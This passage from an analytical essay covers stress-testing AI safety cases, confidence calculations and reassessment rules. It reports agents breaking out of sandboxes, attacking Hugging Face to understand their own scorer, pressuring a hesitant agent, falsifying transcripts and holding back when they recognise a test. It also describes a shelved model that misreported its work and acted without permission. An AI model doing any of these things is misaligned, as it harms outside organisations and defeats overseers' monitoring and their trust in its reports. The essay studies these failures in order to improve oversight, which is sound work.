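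| A dependency on the developer's list fails | Two kinds of isolation depend on one package service | Yes, if a scenario removes it |
| Harm takes a route nobody listed | Agents attack an outside company to learn about their own test | No |
| The description of the test environment is false | An "isolated" evaluation can reach real organisations | Rarely |
| The model behaves differently when tested | It recognises the test and holds back | Rarely |
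| The organisation changes slowly | A warning in May doesn't reach the people deciding in July | Rarely |

Stress tests work well on numbers, margins and dependencies that someone has already written down, because the test only has to change them. They can miss hazards that nobody has listed. OpenAI observes on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, but a hazard analysis such as STPA can find some of them in advance.

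The Hugging Face attack shows how strange the motive for an unlisted route can be. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. METR believes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand this scorer, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check, so the agents acted on a false belief about their own test. A scenario writer who knew how the scorer worked would have had no reason to consider this route.

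Messages between agents also created pressures that testing one agent at a time would miss. One agent reasoned that it should not harm an outside company's real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A developer who tested the first agent alone might have recorded its hesitation as evidence for the Conduct claim.

False descriptions are hard to find because the people who design the stress test usually work from the same documents as everyone else. If those documents describe a network as closed, every scenario will start from a closed network. The developer should therefore inspect the environment directly, for example by having a person try to open a connection from inside it before each batch of runs. The developer should also inspect the records. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated,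 though only on a small scale. A count of violations based on such transcripts could be too low.

Stress tests miss slow change because they describe the system on one date. OpenAI notes that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Knowledge within OpenAI was also scattered. A team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff took the package service offline about 40 days after that first sighting. A scenario can include delays like this if it specifies who would notice a problem, whom they would have to tell, and who has the authority to stop the system, but few people writing scenarios about a model would think to include its developer's reporting lines.

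### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change the model's behaviour, so it threatens any claim that rests on good behaviour in tests, including the claim about the coding agent.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, looked for scheming in artificial situations and tested a training method meant to prevent it. The method significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. The models were also getting better at recognising such situations as tests, which made the improvement hard to interpret. In an experimental OpenAI training run from the same period, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that a model trained this way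 may have either stopped scheming or learned to scheme better.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, h its rate of harmful behaviour when it takes the situation for real, and k its rate when it knows it is being tested. The test then measures

observed rate = (1 − w) × h + w × k

Suppose the true rate h is 1% and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so k is zero. The developer runs 300 independent attempts to detect the problem.

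| Tests the model recognises | Observed rate | Chance of seeing no failure in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.98% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 0.79% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 74% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

If a model recognises 20.6% of tests, it would take only about 380 runs to get the same assurance as 300 runs of an unaware model. At 90%, it would take 3,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

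The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the developer knows w, which in practice they don't. They can look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and Astra already controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. Awareness probably also varies between scenarios. One about stealing passwords from a bank may look much more like a test than one about fixing a spreadsheet, so the model may be most aware of being tested in the scenarios where its behaviour matters most.

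Adding more scenarios doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, because the scenarios tend to share whatever gives the test away. If the model can recognize a test because the customers have no history, the websites never change and every task contains a temptation, it can do so in the thousandth scenario as easily as in the first. The extra runs narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. More severe scenarios may even make the test easier to recognize, since rare and dramatic combinations look less like ordinary work. Making the tests resemble real use is more useful. OpenAI recommends this after its experience with the long-running model, and suggests matching both the kinds of task and their length.

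Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and behaved worse because of it, since their whole effort was aimed at the scorer. In the formula, k was larger than h. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of real tasks but in 10% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises a fifth of them, the developer will measure 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate. A developer who knows only that the model recognises some tests therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

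### Passing a test based on a known incident

An obvious way to improve a safety case after an incident is to add the incident to the tests. In October 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack against its strengthened monitoring. Business Today reports that in the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

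That is a real improvement on July, when, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports, the company was not running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations. A failed replay would have been alarming, but a successful one is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had tuned them with this one in mind. Suppose a developer thinks a monitor is equally likely to be general, and catch 90% of new incidents, or narrow, and catch 20%. If the developer has improved the monitor until it catches the known incident, either kind will pass the replay, so the odds stay even. If the monitor catches an incident that nobody used in building it, the chance that it is general rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

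A replay also can't show how agents would respond to the new safeguards. When OpenAI tested its monitor for the long-running model, it recreated the situations and let the model act again, which partly avoids this problem. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. But the sample was small, and the model didn't always attempt the same action again.

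An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the evaluation continue. It has since tightened its rules on when staff must pause, but replaying logs tests only the monitor, not how staff respond to its alerts.

The events of early July show how quickly a repair can become outdated. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and a test that repeated the June break-in would presumably have passed, but the agents found another flaw in about a day. The repair also did not change the model, which had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were available. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* says that a company which patches one problem after another without finding the underlying cause is "sitting on a time bomb". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges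 independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for independent investigations of root causes, including whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them.

OpenAI's monitors did better in an unplanned incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is stronger evidence than the replay, although the incident again involved a model leaving its sandbox, which OpenAI had spent the summer preparing for.

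### False alarms

A sound safety case can also fail a stress test, sometimes just by chance. Suppose the Review claim fails if engineers catch fewer than 90% of planted faults, and their true rate is 93%. In a trial with 100 faults, they will fall below 90% about 9% of the time. If the developer runs ten such trials, the chance that at least one fails is about 61%, so adding scenarios makes a false alarm more likely. The developer can reduce this risk by planting more faults in each trial, or by repeating a failed trial before acting on it, provided that they set the rule for repeats in advance, like the threshold.

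Other false alarms arise because the test conditions differ from those the safety case covers. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often its agents compromised infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. The experiments were preliminary, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. But if the result is even roughly right, an estimate of the risk from ordinary ChatGPT use based on the July behaviour would be far too high. That behaviour was still decisive evidence about the evaluation itself, which lacked those protections.

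Scenarios that seem far-fetched are the hardest to judge. A developer who has to satisfy every scenario anyone can invent will never release anything, and will probably stop taking the tests seriously. Yet if someone had proposed the Hugging Face attack in June, a sensible reviewer might well have rejected it as science fiction. It helps to judge whether the conditions are plausible separately from whether the whole story is. By late June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and misuse the package service, and the company had trained its models to persist. A scenario that combined those conditions deserved a test, however odd its ending, because there was evidence for each of them, which is not true of a scenario in which every safeguard fails in the same minute for no stated reason.

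Developers can also treat a failed scenario as a reason to investigate further before they reach a verdict. OpenAI's monitoring is similar. Diario TI reports that its first layer uses probes that take little compute, which OpenAI set to catch as much as possible even if that means more false alarms, and that later layers examine the flagged cases more thoroughly. For the coding agent, if a claim fails in a written analysis, the developer might run a small experiment. If it fails there too, the developer might check whether the conditions could occur after launch. If the Review claim fails only at a workload that no customer will reach, the developer can enforce a limit below that workload.

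A defender of stress tests could answer most of these complaints by saying that the tests are meant to find weak assumptions, not to predict incidents. An engineer who calculates the load at which a bridge would collapse isn't predicting that the bridge will ever carry it. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. A test in June would have succeeded if it had shown that the agents' isolation depended on a single package service, and OpenAI could have acted on that finding without knowing what the agents would do with an internet connection.

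The reply is right about what to ask of a scenario, and it removes much of the hindsight problem, because a writer only has to name the assumption that might fail, not the event that would make it fail. But it works only for assumptions that somebody has identified. It also doesn't tell the developer which weak assumptions to fix first, and almost every safety case has many. To decide that, the developer needs a rough idea of how likely each one is to fail, which requires some forecasting.

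## Which evidence survives, and what the developer does next

A failed scenario rarely ruins a whole safety case. Some claims may still rest on good evidence, while others need new tests or no longer make sense. The developer has to sort the claims into these groups before deciding whether to launch, and may also find a smaller launch that they could defend.

### Tracing a scenario through the claims

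The developer starts with the conditions that a scenario changes and finds every assumption that depends on them. A claim is intact if its assumptions still hold and its evidence still describes the system in use. It is weakened if the evidence remains relevant but the change has raised a doubt. It is lost if an assumption is now false or the evidence describes something too different to be useful.

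The table shows three possible releases of the coding agent. The last row contains the assumption missing from the original case, that the claims won't all fail for the same reason.

| Claim | Successor, nothing else changed | Open sign-up, nothing else changed | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Lost | Weakened | Lost |
| Users | Intact | Lost | Lost |
| Isolation | Weakened | Intact | Lost |
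| Review | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |
| Conduct | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |
| Separate failures | Weakened | Weakened | Lost |

Either change alone only weakens the Conduct claim. The old simulation provides some evidence of how a related model would behave, and of how the current model would handle new customers' tasks. But it didn't include the new model, the new customers or an internet connection, so it provides almost no evidence of what would happen with all three together.

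No claims survive for the planned release, but the Users claim would stand as it is if the developer gave the successor to the same 50 firms under the old restrictions (the first column). In that case, the developer could restore or refute the Capability claim within weeks by running new hacking tests, and the other claims would need further tests rather than a new argument.

The developer records each doubt as a defeater. A useful entry includes the claim it threatens, the scenario that revealed it, and the result that would settle it. For example, an entry might say that the successor may escape from a sandbox that stopped the developer's security staff, that this threatens the Isolation claim, and that 300 attempts by the successor with no escape would settle it. The developer should also keep refuted defeaters, along with the reason each was refuted, because that reason may depend on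 deployment conditions. For instance, the developer may have answered the objection that the agent could publish a faulty package by pointing out that it had no internet access, but that answer stops being valid when the agent goes online.

### Defeaters and confidence in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this record-keeping part of the safety case. Writers set out the argument for a claim, then the defeaters, then the doubts that remain after addressing them. They aim for an argument so well supported that no credible new doubt would overturn the decision.

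Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to an inability argument about hacking. They recommend explicitly asking challengers to find flaws, and including people from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They prioritize defeaters by how likely each one is to prove right, how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, and how much work it would take to resolve. The coding agent's developer can use the same criteria to rank the weak assumptions found in a stress test, although the ranking still depends on rough probabilities.

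Confidence in a claim differs from the risk it describes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster can say that it will probably be sunny, and past forecasts can show how often such statements turn out right. Similarly, the coding agent's developer might be 95% confident that the chance of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000. The developer could raise that confidence without new tests by claiming only that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, but this claim might be too weak to justify a release.

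To calculate confidence in a whole argument, Assurance 2.0 offers two methods. One multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The sum gives a lower limit whether or not the components are independent. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both to a fragment of their safety case with only seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component:

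0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%, and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 95.1%

They doubt that developers could reach 99.3% for claims that depend on uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

Suppose the coding agent's developer was 99% confident in each of the six rows of the table. Both methods then give about 94% confidence in the whole case. The developer now plans to give the successor to the 50 firms. New hacking tests bring Capability back to 99% and Users is still at 99%, but each of the other four rows has dropped to 90%. Confidence in the whole case falls to 64% if the developer multiplies the rows and 58% if it adds up the doubts.

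The four doubts all come from the same upgrade, so neither number is quite right. All four may disappear if the successor turns out only slightly stronger, or be justified if it is much stronger. The chance that every claim holds could then be as high as 90%, but in the remaining cases the developer would lose four protections at once. A manager should therefore see the shared cause as well as the total.

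Both methods also treat the whole argument as failing if any one claim fails. The claims in the coding agent's safety case partly back each other up, so one can fail without causing harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues say that separate lines of argument for the same claim might ease the problem, but they leave open whether realistic methods can ever provide enough confidence when the potential harms are catastrophic.

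Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had language models estimate the probabilities by playing a panel of experts. This makes the estimates reproducible, which estimates from human panels rarely are. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and different language models tend to make the same forecasting errors. The researchers found it hard to put numbers on confidence at all, and think the greater benefit of trying is that it improves the safety case.

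### When old test results still count

Suppose the current agent has made 3,000 independent escape attempts in conditions representative of its use, and all failed. The developer can then be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 0.1%, by the same calculation that gave a limit of 1% for 300 attempts.

This bound covers only the same agent doing the same mix of work. If a share u of future use is of an untested kind, the results place no limit on how often the agent escapes there. In the worst case it always does:

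worst-case rate = (1 − u) × 0.1% + u × 100%

| Share of use of an untested kind | Bound after 3,000 clean runs | Bound after 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.09% | 10.01% |

If only 1% of use is new, the bound is already above the 1% limit that the developer set for Isolation, and no number of further runs of the old kind will bring it below that limit. A few runs of the new kind do much more. Suppose the developer gives the current agent internet access, and 40% of its tasks then use it. Another 300 clean runs with access would limit the escape rate in those tasks to about 1%, so the combined bound would be 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%. (Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the combined one holds with at least 90%.)

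The worst case is often far too pessimistic. If the developer could show that the agent escapes in at most 10% of the untested tasks, and those tasks made up 1% of use, the bound would rise only to about 0.2%. But the developer needs a reason to believe the 10% figure, such as a firewall that blocks most routes out.

After a model upgrade, the tests the old model failed are usually better evidence than the ones it passed. If the current agent can break out of its sandbox, its successor presumably can too, but failing to break out shows little about what a stronger agent could do. This applies to capabilities but not to conduct, since a newer model may behave better than the one it replaces.

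Evidence about people and components can also survive a change that doesn't affect them. The checks on the 50 firms remain good evidence about those firms, but not about anyone else. The code review trial still shows how carefully engineers read at a given workload, but the successor's faults may be harder to spot, so it no longer shows how many faults they catch.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

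The worst-case bound leaves out the developer's beliefs about the new system, for example that extra safety training has probably made it no worse. Conservative Bayesian inference can include such beliefs. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software and self-driving cars.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the tests. Few assessors can justify one. In the conservative version, the assessor needs to state only a few beliefs they can defend. The result is the most pessimistic conclusion from any prior distribution that fits those beliefs. This method usually assumes that test runs are independent and that the failure rate stays constant during testing.

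Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) applied this to changed systems and settings in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*. They considered an assessor who has a clean record for the old system and an argument that the new one is at least as safe. They found that stating the argument formally can greatly increase confidence in the new system, though not always. They also found that similar-sounding beliefs about improvement can support very different conclusions.

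A hypothetical calculation for the coding agent shows how. Before any tests, the developer is 90% sure that the current agent's escape rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the successor's rate in its new setting will be no higher than the current agent's. The current agent then makes n attempts without escaping. The developer wants to know how confident they can be that the successor's rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

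| Clean runs by the current agent | "90% sure, whatever the current agent's true rate" | "90% sure overall" |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 89% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% | 28% |

In the middle column, confidence can never exceed 90%, because the developer was only 90% sure that the change was harmless and tests of the old agent can't settle that. The last column comes from the formula

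confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The smallest possible chance that both beliefs are true is 0.8. In the worst case, the first 0.1 is the chance that the current agent never escapes but the successor does. The second 0.1 is the chance that the current agent's rate is just above 1 in 1,000 and the successor's is no better.

More clean runs can reduce confidence in the successor, because a very long clean record fits best with an agent that was unable to escape at all, and an upgrade may remove that inability. The developer can claim the middle column only by showing that the successor is just as likely to be no worse than the old agent even if the old record was perfect. One way might be to show that the sandbox also held against strong human attackers, so that its record doesn't depend on the agent being weak.

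The method requires the developer to say exactly what they believe about the upgrade, which is useful even if nobody trusts the percentages. But no developer appears to have used it to carry evidence from one AI agent to the next, and its assumptions may not fit. In AISI's July test, for instance, runs weren't independent because agents found what earlier ones had left behind.

### Margins and triggers

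A safety margin is the distance between the estimated risk and the limit. In the hypothetical misuse calculation, the risk could grow 20-fold before reaching the limit of 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the number of attempts grew by 10% a month and nothing else changed, that margin would last about 31 months. If the chance of passing the safeguards and the chance of success also grew by 10% a month, the risk would grow by 33% a month and the margin would last about ten months.

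Separate alarms on each number can therefore miss a large rise in total risk. If each of the three alarms goes off only when its number has risen fivefold, the risk can rise almost 125-fold without triggering any of them. To be sure of catching a 20-fold rise, the developer would have to set each alarm at about 2.7 times its number's starting value. It is better to recalculate the total risk regularly and base the alarm on that.

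The trigger also has to leave time to respond. At 33% growth a month, a developer who needs a month to tighten the safeguards must start when the estimate reaches 0.15. This works for gradual growth, but a product launch or a published jailbreak can use up the whole margin in a day. The developer therefore also needs triggers for events, such as any new tool, new group of users or change of model.

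Once a claim is weakened or lost, the developer can restrict the release, add a safeguard or stop. For the coding agent, a restricted release looks best. After new hacking tests and 300 escape attempts, the successor would go first to the 50 firms, offline and with full review. If the claims held, some of the firms could get access to a list of approved sites, and customers with proven identities could join later. Each step would produce evidence for the next. But the developer would have to trace the whole combination of changes at each step, because small, separately approved changes still add up to the same planned release.

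Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise three timing problems with the claim, in their RobotCorp case, that the firm could take its coding agent out of service. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the agent's capability can grow while the claim is in force. Some of the agent's code may also be in products the firm has already shipped, and switching off the agent wouldn't remove a back door from that code.

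### What the rules on reassessment require

The one-month response time in the safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues is reasonable where attackers need weeks to finish an attempt, but would be far too slow for an agent that causes harm by itself. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face eight days after it began.

OpenAI has since adopted a much faster rule for such cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that teams have 30 minutes to show that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers training and evaluation that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it depends on both capability and tool access.

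The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. It requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment, for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, and for people getting round the safeguards. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They have to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. For their most capable models, they normally have to update the reports every six months anyway.

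OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with the Code and a California law. It treats a single capability test result as a lower limit on a model's capabilities, because scaffolds and prompting improve. As an example of a safety margin, it says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also provides for shorter evaluations when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

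| Rule | What triggers it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards case by Clymer and colleagues | Estimated misuse risk rises towards the threshold | One month |
| OpenAI's rule on alerts | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | 30 minutes |
| EU Code of Practice | Good reason to think the justification has failed | A reasonable time, with regular updates every six months |
| OpenAI's framework | The same, with OpenAI deciding every six months whether to update | After a full risk assessment |

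OpenAI's framework lets the company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. On its own, this exemption would cover a model that has gained thousands of new users and an internet connection. A separate trigger should cover this case, because it applies when changes in the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems "materially increase risk", but it depends on someone noticing the increase.

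Neither the Code nor the framework requires a developer to test changes in capability and deployment conditions together, but both allow it. A developer who must list the conditions under which a justification would fail could use a stress test to find them and include combinations in the list. They could also comply by listing each condition separately.

### OpenAI's safety cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

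OpenAI began to move towards safety cases with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company said that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

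Several checks in the guidelines would suit a stress test. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. The team must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) from the latest runs. This tests existing isolation against a new level of capability, but it covers only part of a joint shift, because the guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

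At about the same time, the WSJ reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later releases.

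The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a finished product because of test results. It is weaker evidence about safety cases, since OpenAI's stated reasons were comparisons with the previous model, and such comparisons need no structured argument. They are a sensible trigger, but they can miss a joint change in capability and deployment conditions, because a new model that behaved as well as the old one but had more tools would pass.

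In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. At each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access". This comes closer than the other rules to assessing the two together. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model trained offline gains access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code when it moves to staff use. Before then, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning and actions, partly by recreating recorded work from OpenAI's coding tool.

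The November post describes an assessment of the combination of model and access that OpenAI is about to deploy. It doesn't require tests of combinations that might arise later, or experiments that separate the model's effect from that of its access. A reviewer could therefore approve internal use without knowing whether the model or its access would matter more at the next step.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes requiring all AI developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. It suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal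 builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Perplexity is a poor trigger for joint shifts because it measures only the model. It would stay the same if a developer added a better scaffold, gave the model internet access or removed a monitor. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations, but doesn't specify that these must cover changes in access or who would enforce the thresholds.

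### Objections to AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that most published work on AI safety cases focuses on the decision to deploy. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights only confirm this. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds no problem has a much weaker argument. They also object to splitting the argument into separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

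The model that led the attack on Hugging Face had trained during weeks when agents could use a forbidden message board. A safety case about deployment alone could easily have left this out. OpenAI's September guidelines extend safety cases to training, but they cover only training, so the company could still end up with separate documents for separate stages. When capability and deployment conditions change together, the developer needs a single case, or at least links between the documents, so that a change in training leads it to review its claims about deployment.

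They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. They find one such fault in a published template for hacking risks, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Nobody could trace a scenario through that claim, because the template states no step that a changed condition might break.

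OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes might help, if the dissenters are free to delay a launch. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues instead devised tests for the person who signs off, who would have to explain the argument, predict what would follow from a change, and say what they don't understand. For the coding agent, an examiner might ask which claims depend on the agent being offline. A manager who couldn't answer would have approved a document without understanding it. The researchers have not yet tried the tests on anyone, so nobody knows whether they work.

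Outside assessors could also make it less likely that a safety case is approved without real scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, but they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether models have attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. No evidence for that claim carries over to a new model. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, but OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of GPT-6 Astra, so an assessment may describe a model that customers no longer use.

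Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in early 2025 that companies probably won't make high-assurance safety cases, which show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, if highly capable AI arrives soon. The work would require delays that competing companies are unlikely to accept. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to cases written at the end of development.

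The reply addresses the worry about reasoning but not the one about incentives. OpenAI has accepted some delay. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and it gave up a release. But these pauses are short compared with the time it might take to reach 99.3% confidence in every component of a large argument, and OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Greenblatt could fairly say that he predicted this kind of "aspirational" safety case.

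A developer who writes a good safety case may still not share it with the companies that use the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in August 2026 that these companies would benefit from a component safety case, which covers the general-purpose model and can be built into a case for their own product. Frontier developers don't currently make these available, so RobotCorp had to try to adapt Google DeepMind's own case.

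This matters for joint shifts because the developer usually decides when the model changes, while the customer decides much of what surrounds it. A firm may connect the coding agent to its payment system in the same week that the developer upgrades the model, and neither would know that both conditions had changed. In a component safety case, the developer could at least list the model version, scaffold and permissions under which each claim holds, and promise notice before any of them changes. The developer might reasonably withhold test details that would help attackers, but the customer needs those details less than the conditions.
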